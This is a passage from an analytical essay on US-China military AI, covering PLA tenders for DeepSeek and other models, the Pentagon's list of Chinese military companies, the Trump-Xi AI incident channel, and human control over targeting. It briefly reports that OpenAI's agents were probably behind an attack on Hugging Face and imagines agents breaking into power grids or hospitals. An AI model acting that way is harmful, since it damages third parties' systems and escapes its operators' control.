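The data also do not show that military-civil fusion created these suppliers. Two thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, when China's whole technology industry was growing fast. The vendors have commercial reasons to bid as well, since a public contract can lead to unadvertised work with better margins than the civilian market offers, and registered military suppliers receive subsidies.

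*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a follow-up study, examined thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from the same two years. The PLA wanted AI to combine data from many sources and speed up decisions, and CSET's summary mentions software to help choose targets. According to The Decoder, many of the requests set short deadlines that allow quick and fairly cheap trials. The requests show what PLA units wanted, but not whether anyone delivered it or whether it worked.

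### DeepSeek and other downloaded models

Both datasets end a month before DeepSeek released R1. In October 2025 Reuters reported a dozen PLA tenders from that year that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen, according to Taipei Times (2025). The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, had found dozens, though Reuters could not verify them all. Its *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* also describes a debate over the model's value to the PLA, in which some powerful institutions are in favour and others are sceptical.

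*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes how PLA units have sought to use DeepSeek. In August 2025 one unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other units wanted DeepSeek to help control groups of unmanned vehicles or to support "psychological attack" and propaganda. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training range (a practice network for hackers) with DeepSeek and other models capable of "intelligent attack".

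A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, published on 20 November, found more requests. The earliest, from October 2024, was for Zhipu's GLM models to run on a military office network. Another described a cyber range in the same terms as the Anhui request, so the two may concern the same project. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) points out that the committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Several groups have now found such documents, which makes them good evidence that PLA units want commercial models, but much weaker evidence of what soldiers do with them.

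A tender that names DeepSeek does not prove that the company works for the army, because whoever wins the contract can download the model and install it without telling DeepSeek. American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash also use Chinese open models, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

American officials allege a closer relationship. In June 2025 an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to Chinese military and intelligence operations, but gave no public proof that the support was willing. Earlier that year the House select committee reported that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, which the US government lists as a Chinese military company, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. China Mobile is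 a telephone carrier with about a billion customers, so the connection is weak evidence that DeepSeek works with the army.

The House committees made a more specific allegation about Zhipu. They reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited its Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. According to IANS, they had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a link between the unit and Zhipu. If they are right, this would be direct contact of a kind that tenders cannot show. But the committees did not report what the visitors discussed, and they relied partly on classified briefings, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

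The PLA also uses AI from American companies that do not want to help it. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with ties to the PLA's Academy of Military Science had built a military chatbot on Meta's open model Llama, although Meta's terms forbade military use. In July 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military-linked researchers widely train their own models on the output of American ones, according to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*. Researchers in one PLA intelligence and cyber unit considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they trained a domestic model to run inside military networks. They first had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise sensitive military code, then trained the domestic model on the summaries.

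Such papers are strong evidence that an experiment took place, since the researchers describe their own work, but soldiers may never use the system tested. Patents are weaker evidence, because an inventor can patent a system that nobody has built. The security company Recorded Future (2025) studied PLA patent applications for AI in intelligence work and could say only that the PLA had "very likely" used particular companies' models.

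McFaul and Bresnick conclude that withholding chips from Chinese AI companies would slow the PLA's progress in AI, because those companies make the models it wants. That is plausible for future models, but the PLA can already run the current ones. In May 2025, one of its laboratories asked for just 16 Nvidia H100s to do research with DeepSeek and Qwen models.

### Why fusion alarms Washington

In his Oxford thesis, Kot attributes the breadth of the chip controls to Washington's difficulty in telling China's civilian buyers from military ones. That difficulty also helps to explain why American officials react so strongly to such incomplete evidence. If he is right, military-civil fusion gives Washington reason to suspect Chinese buyers even if nobody diverts a chip. Washington has restricted more Chinese organisations as more of them have appeared to have links with the PLA.

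On this account, Beijing's attempt to strengthen its army with civilian technology has made that technology harder for Chinese civilians to buy. Export controls may also reinforce military-civil fusion, because a company that loses its American suppliers has to rely more on the Chinese state.

The contracts in CSET's data support part of the argument, since an outsider would struggle to guess that many of the small firms and civilian universities involved supply the army. But the thesis does not establish how much of American policy this explains. Washington might have restricted a richer and more powerful China even if its army had bought nothing from private firms. Kot cautions that integration is hard to measure, and says he wants to clarify how American policymakers think without endorsing it.

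### The list of Chinese military companies

The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", which Congress ordered in a defence law for 2021, applies this reasoning to individual firms. A company qualifies if it operates directly or indirectly in the United States and the Pentagon judges that it contributes to China's military or defence industry, according to *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD to list of firms* (Avcıoğlu, 2026). Congress defined contribution broadly, so it can include affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology or knowingly accepting help under certain state technology programmes.

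On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon expanded the list from about 130 entities to 188. It added Alibaba, Baidu and the car maker BYD because of their affiliation with the ministry, according to WKYU's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD* (2026). It added Unitree, which makes robot dogs, because the Chinese government had recognised the company as an innovative smaller firm. A company can be listed on either ground without having sold anything to the army. Since the ministry regulates the whole industry, a loose test of affiliation could cover almost any large Chinese technology company.

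Alibaba denied being a military company or part of any military-civil fusion strategy, and Baidu called the suggestion "entirely baseless". The Chinese Embassy accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". Alibaba also threatened legal action, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Companies on the Pentagon's list may still do business in the United States, but the Pentagon has been unable to sign contracts with them since 30 June, and being on the list can frighten investors.

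Chinese companies have had mixed results challenging their Pentagon listings in American courts. In 2021 a judge suspended the phone maker Xiaomi's listing, which was made under an earlier law and based partly on a state award to the company's founder. The Pentagon then removed Xiaomi from the list. In 2025 another judge upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI. He rejected several of the Pentagon's arguments but accepted that DJI had received state recognition and that its drones had substantial military uses.

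Diplomacy also seems to affect the list. The Pentagon published a version in February 2026 and withdrew it within minutes, and Bloomberg reported that the White House had called. The list also doesn't match the procurement evidence well. It names famous companies on broad grounds, while the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors in CSET's data faced no American sanctions when the study appeared in September 2025. Targeting those firms one by one would take far more work. Bresnick sees momentum behind a "sledgehammer approach because it's easy", according to CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*.

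### Who can refuse?

The American and Chinese governments both claim some power to compel companies, as Hegseth's threat against Anthropic showed on the American side. Anthropic argued its case in public and in court, which no Chinese AI company is known to have done. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and would be unlikely to rule against the army. Chinese companies do sometimes resist the state quietly. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and Tencent were refusing to hand over customers' loan data to a credit agency backed by the central bank. But foreigners would rarely hear about it if a company quietly refused to work for the PLA.

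Chinese companies' promises about military use are hard to assess. In October 2022 Unitree joined Boston Dynamics and four other robot makers in promising not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. McFaul and Bresnick have since found PLA requests for Unitree's robot dogs. Unitree may have meant its promise, because the army could buy the robots from a dealer and arm them itself. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company broke its promise or the army obtained and armed the robots without its help. Anthropic could not have watched how the Pentagon used Claude either, but the public at least learned from their dispute what limits Anthropic had asked for and that the Pentagon had refused them.

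A promise by the Chinese state might be easier to carry out than an American one, because Beijing could make its companies comply without years of lawsuits. It would also be harder to check, because journalists, court records and whistleblowers are more likely to expose a broken promise in the United States. However, a new American president could openly abandon a predecessor's promise.

Some evidence suggests that the American and Chinese systems are becoming more alike. He and Heeks point to the Pentagon's multibillion-dollar contracts with Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and cite the AI Now Institute's view that joint projects between government, the military and technology companies have institutionalised the idea of an arms race. Under Hu Jintao, Chinese policymakers studied American methods of combining civilian and military research, and some of the PLA's quick trials resemble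 the Pentagon's Replicator programme for cheap drones. The US government has taken a large stake in a rare-earth miner and a cut of Nvidia's sales in China, which looks more like Beijing's way of managing industry.

American companies can fight their government in court and sometimes win. Anthropic won one of its two cases, and even Xiaomi, a Chinese company, beat the Pentagon in an American court. There is no public record of anything comparable in China. This difference matters a great deal to the companies, but less to a planner in Beijing, who has to prepare for the AI that the Pentagon has already bought. OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI were free to turn down the Pentagon's terms, and all three reportedly accepted military use of their models for any lawful purpose.

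## What have the United States and China agreed about military AI, and could it hold?

Both armies want commercial AI, and neither government can see how the other's soldiers use it. But since 2024 American and Chinese leaders have reached some understandings about the dangers, none of them in a treaty. They agreed that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that the two governments should warn each other of serious AI incidents. If the US treasury secretary has reported it correctly, they also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions.

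### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (Pakistan Today, 2024) lists Chinese delegates from the foreign ministry, the internet regulator and the ministries for technology, planning and industry, and American delegates from the National Security Council and the State and Commerce departments. It lists no delegates from either country's armed forces. China objected at the meeting to American technology restrictions, and the two sides did not hold a second round.

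Earlier that month, a State Department official had publicly urged China and Russia to join the United States, Britain and France in promising that only people would decide to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this statement in their accounts of the meeting.

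Like those earlier promises, the sentence covers only the decision to launch. Some later summaries overstate it. *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, describes an agreement "prohibiting AI control of autonomous weapons", but Biden and Xi made no such agreement.

The subject then lapsed for more than a year. China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the two leaders did not discuss it in depth, and no talks had followed by May 2026 (CNAS, 2026).

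In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. The Americans proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI as part of that round of trade negotiations. The Geneva meeting two years earlier had also been called the first dialogue.

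Trump and Xi endorsed the plan in Washington on 25 September. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House called these a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". It also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese announcements continued to use "AI".

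The difference in names could matter if the two sides ever disagree about what they must report. Superintelligence in the usual sense does not exist yet, so a channel for incidents involving it would go unused. The White House evidently means AI in general, but neither side has published a definition of an "incident". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether it would include a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash, and "who sits at each end" of the line.

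### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and later that no major operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

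The effect of the promise depends on which decisions it covers. If a human had to take part in every military decision, both navies would have to change equipment they already use. The American Phalanx gun and the Chinese Type 730 can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, because a person would be too slow. If the promise covers only the decision to launch a major operation, it changes almost nothing, since no president would let software begin an invasion.

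The American government broadcaster VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but he did not mention military decisions. The two leaders may have agreed on more than China wanted to publish, or Bessent may have described a general remark about human control as a military commitment.

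Unwritten assurances between rivals have a poor record. In February 1990 the US secretary of state, James Baker, told Mikhail Gorbachev that NATO's jurisdiction would not move east if Germany reunified. Nobody wrote that into a treaty, and Moscow and Washington still disagree about what Baker meant and whether it bound anyone. The Shenzhen understanding is also unwritten, which makes it weaker than the Lima one, although it covers far more military activity.

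The dialogue was supposed to supply the missing detail. According to the Taiwanese newspaper site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the two governments set its next meeting for 27 November. News coverage up to early December does not show whether the officials met that day or, if they did, what they agreed. Trump and Xi have another chance to publish something in Miami in mid-December.

### How the Cold War channels worked

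Lonergan judges the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and lower the risk of war through accident or misunderstanding. She points out that they are not arms control, since they don't slow either country's AI, change the balance between the two countries or include any way to enforce or verify compliance. The Soviet Union and the United States had many confidence-building measures, and two of the most successful worked in quite different ways.

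During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a letter from Nikita Khrushchev took about half a day to reach John F. Kennedy. Khrushchev broadcast a later message over Radio Moscow to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, so each leader wrote in his own language, and his counterpart had time to get an accurate translation and think about the reply. Operators sent test messages every hour. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the war.

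The hotline survived because it cost almost nothing, exposed no secrets and left each leader free to say whatever he liked. Hourly tests also meant that nobody had to wonder in a crisis whether it worked.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement required more of the United States and the Soviet Union. Their ships had spent the 1960s shadowing and harassing each other, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. It didn't limit the number or type of ships. Officers from both navies met every year, largely out of public view, and used logs and photographs to review the past year's incidents.

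By American counts, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the early 1980s. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. The agreement didn't stop deliberate acts. In 1988 Soviet ships acting on orders bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, because Moscow claimed they had no right to be there.

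This agreement lasted because both navies stood to lose ships and men, and because the officers who negotiated it had authority over the captains who had to follow it. A captain whose ship had nearly been rammed could also identify and photograph the ship responsible.

AI incidents lack that last advantage. A ministry that finds an intruder in its network may not know for days whose agent it was, and the other government may not know either. The new arrangement can work like the hotline, by letting a leader say "this was not us" or "this was ours, and we did not intend it". It can't yet work like the naval agreement, because the two sides have no common rules for how agents should behave.

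### Will anyone answer?

China and the United States already hold military talks on maritime safety under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. Officers met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November, on the same days as the Shenzhen summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing AI dialogue that draws on this experience. They find that Washington and Beijing can keep such talks going when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful.

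The record is less reassuring when relations are bad. After a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided in April 2001, the American ambassador struggled for hours to get Chinese officials to take his calls. Beijing cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart. Chinese leaders withhold talks when they are angry. Soviet leaders sometimes did the same, but the American and Soviet navies mostly kept meeting.

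The AI channel may escape this because it belongs to the trade negotiations, which both governments have strong reasons to protect. Bessent and He know each other well and answer directly to their leaders. But if the trade talks fail when the tariff truce runs out in January, the AI dialogue could fail with them, even if neither side has any complaint about it. A treasury secretary and a vice premier are also the wrong people to call in the middle of the night about an intrusion into a missile unit's computers. For that, the two governments would need a duty officer at each end who could demand immediate answers from technical agencies.

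Commentary in China has proposed some of the missing detail. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the state-linked commentary account 玉渊谭天 wanted the November meeting to settle what counts as a serious risk and which model behaviour amounts to a loss of control. It also called for rules on which incidents to report, how fast and with what information, and on what happens to a side that fails to report. The hotline required nothing like that last rule. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in the Chinese magazine Caixin, Abiri argued that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

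In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing methods would not commit either government to act on the results.

Analysts disagree about how much further agreement to seek. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 licences, wants agreements that would probably place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the talks could define red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and autonomous escalation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that both expect too much from the next phase, and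 that McGuire's plan would treat the dialogue as if it were an arms control negotiation.

Scholars at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing suggest starting with misuse by people outside government, such as criminals who use AI for hacking or to make biological weapons. They call this the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. They are probably right, because neither government would have to restrain itself. For the same reason, such an agreement would do little to reassure either side about the other's military.

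Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance*, written jointly by American and Chinese experts, proposes two kinds of measures. Governance measures would make a military crisis caused by AI less likely, and preparedness measures would protect civilians if one happened. Governance measures range from joint statements to better communication and binding agreements, and include Bessent's understanding and the incident channel. Preparedness is easier to agree on because neither side has to describe or change its weapons. But political disputes still appear in this joint work. In its Chinese part, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao complains that Washington has widened its definition of national security to justify investment screening, export controls and the blacklisting of Chinese firms.

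### Twenty seconds per target

Suppose that during a war over Taiwan, an officer reviews targets proposed by software that combines satellite pictures, radar and intercepted signals. The officer looks at each target for 20 seconds and approves it, which makes 180 targets an hour. If the software is wrong about one in ten, 18 of those are mistakes, and the officer can rarely identify them in 20 seconds.

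Something like this may already have happened. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing interviews with intelligence officers, that soldiers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds on each person a program called Lavender had marked as a militant, although they knew it made errors in roughly 10% of cases. The Israeli army denied using the system this way and said its analysts checked targets independently.

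Whether the officer is in control depends on how one interprets the promise. The Czech site Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether it would be enough for a human to approve the whole operation, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. The officer meets both standards, and fails only a stricter one that requires the person who approves a strike to have the time, information and authority to refuse it.

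Neither government has accepted that test. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons lets commanders decide what level of human judgment is appropriate. China told the UN in 2018 that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them narrowly. The definition covered only lethal weapons that operate without human control from start to finish, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that go beyond what people expected. A weapon with an off switch, or one that needed a person to press "approve", would fall outside it.

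Since 2019, Brookings and the Tsinghua centre have run an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts, who decided that they needed glossaries of AI terms. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) gives American and Chinese definitions side by side so that each side can see what the other means. The teams have added terms since, but they have not agreed on a single set of definitions. The Chinese experts have begun to define "meaningful human control", according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025), but the phrase is missing from the American terms.

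A useful definition would have to address the officer's working conditions. It could limit how many strikes one person may approve in an hour, or require the software to show its evidence as well as its conclusion. It could also require commanders to track refusals, since an officer who has approved 1,000 recommendations in a row is probably not judging them. Better training would also help, and Modern Diplomacy suggests that each country could improve its commanders' training without waiting for the other.

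The other side could confirm almost none of this, for the same reasons that other limits on military AI are hard to verify. Published doctrine, exercises and the pace of strikes would give some hints. If an army with a small staff hit 2,000 targets in a day, a rival could infer that nobody had examined each target for long, but only after the war had started.

Another drawback of promising human control is that it makes accidents harder to excuse. If a machine-recommended strike hits a Chinese ship by mistake, Washington might want to blame a software fault, but that is much harder to believe after a promise that a person approves every strike. A military that takes the promise seriously therefore has more reason to check its targets, and one that doesn't may make an accident look deliberate.

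The nuclear promise is much easier to keep, which is the best reason to expect it to hold. Presidents and party leaders don't want to give up the power to launch, least of all to a program that might use it wrongly. Under the Lima statement, each leader therefore only has to do what he would do anyway. Conventional war is different because speed wins battles, which tempts both the Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army to rely on AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought AI to decide faster than its enemies. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

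Several proposals would therefore start by making the nuclear promise more precise. CNAS recommends moving the subject from summits to working-level talks among experts. Breaking Defense (2025) published a proposal to bring in the other nuclear powers and have officials work out implementation and verification. Experts could start by asking how much of the warning and advice that reaches a leader may come from a machine, which the Lima sentence leaves open.

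### The wider talks

Governments have been discussing military AI in larger groups for over a decade, and have made less progress the closer they come to binding rules. In February 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Governments that endorse it promise to test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch them off. More than 50 have endorsed it, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, but China and Russia have not. The first draft also included a commitment to keep human control over nuclear decisions. Washington dropped it from the final version in November 2023, a year before Biden secured the same commitment from Xi.

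Another series of summits, on responsible AI in the military domain, began in The Hague in the same month as the American declaration. China and the United States both endorsed its general call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more specific document but China did not. Neither joined the declaration at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that the Chinese delegation there still spoke in favour of "human-centered" military AI. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian research centre CIGI, reports that Israel and Russia also refused to sign.

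Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, have discussed binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. An expert group worked on possible rules, with instructions to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. A single objection can block a decision, so the members can adopt only rules that the most reluctant of them will accept. A Russian diplomat told a UN debate in May 2023 that human control was the priority for many delegations, but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

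Supporters of a ban could negotiate their own treaty elsewhere, as campaigners against landmines did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, although it made landmines harder to buy and their use harder to justify. A similar treaty on AI would be a poor substitute for one those three countries accepted, because they matter most in AI.

The understandings between Trump and Xi lack the written definitions and many signatures of the larger talks, but the two presidents have each other's attention, which the larger talks have lost. Washington and Beijing could borrow some of the wording from those talks. For instance, they could promise each other in writing to be able to switch a system off, which fits China's own definition.

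### When companies own the systems

A promise between presidents binds their governments, but companies own most of the AI that could cause an incident, and they take no part in the negotiations. Whether this matters depends on what the presidents promise.

Companies' cooperation matters least for human control of weapons, because the armed forces write their own procedures. The Pentagon could limit an officer to ten approvals an hour without asking any supplier. Companies could still help or hinder through the screens they design. A program that shows how uncertain it is and the evidence against a target gives an officer more to judge than one that shows only a red square and a button. But a supplier that cannot see how the military uses its model could not assure Beijing that the military was following the rule.

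The incident channel depends almost entirely on companies. A government can only pass on what it has heard, and OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to find out that its agents were probably responsible. American companies face little legal pressure to report quickly. California gives the largest developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, though the rules cover attacks and breakdowns in general and were not written for AI models that misbehave. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese power grid, the grid's operator might tell Beijing before Washington knew anything was wrong.

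States have solved a problem like this before. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, Moscow said nothing for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the fallout. That September governments adopted a convention that requires each member to notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders. The United States and China are both members, and the convention covers private as well as state-owned plants. It works for private plants because regulators license them, keep inspectors in or near them and can punish an operator who hides an accident.

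No American regulator has that kind of authority over AI developers. Congress could give one the power to demand a report within hours, and the rest of the arrangement with China could then rely on that power. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator whom 玉渊谭天 interviewed, suggested that his state could go first and build trust with China while Washington moved slowly. California already receives incident reports and has signed climate memoranda with Chinese agencies. But the US Constitution bars states from making agreements with foreign powers without the consent of Congress, so a state could more easily share lessons with Beijing than promise to warn it.

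Even without a law, companies could keep records detailed enough to show what an agent did and on whose instructions, and hand them to the government quickly. A complete log might convince a suspicious Chinese official who would not believe a bare denial from the White House. Companies could also agree with each other on whom to call, as banks do when they see a fraud spreading. Engineers at the Chinese and American companies that build the best models understand these failures far better than Bessent or He does.

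Companies may not volunteer, however. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote before the September talks that the main groups may not take up the idea of slowing development until one of the two governments signals that it is a priority. Companies compete at home and abroad, and each incident they report embarrasses them, when a rival might have kept a similar one quiet. American companies may also hesitate to send technical details to the Chinese government, which American agencies accuse of tolerating the copying of the companies' models.

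Open-weight models are an even harder case. If someone in a third country downloads a Chinese model and its agent breaks into an American hospital, both Beijing and the developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, may know nothing about it. If Beijing said so through the channel, a truthful denial would sound the same as a false one.
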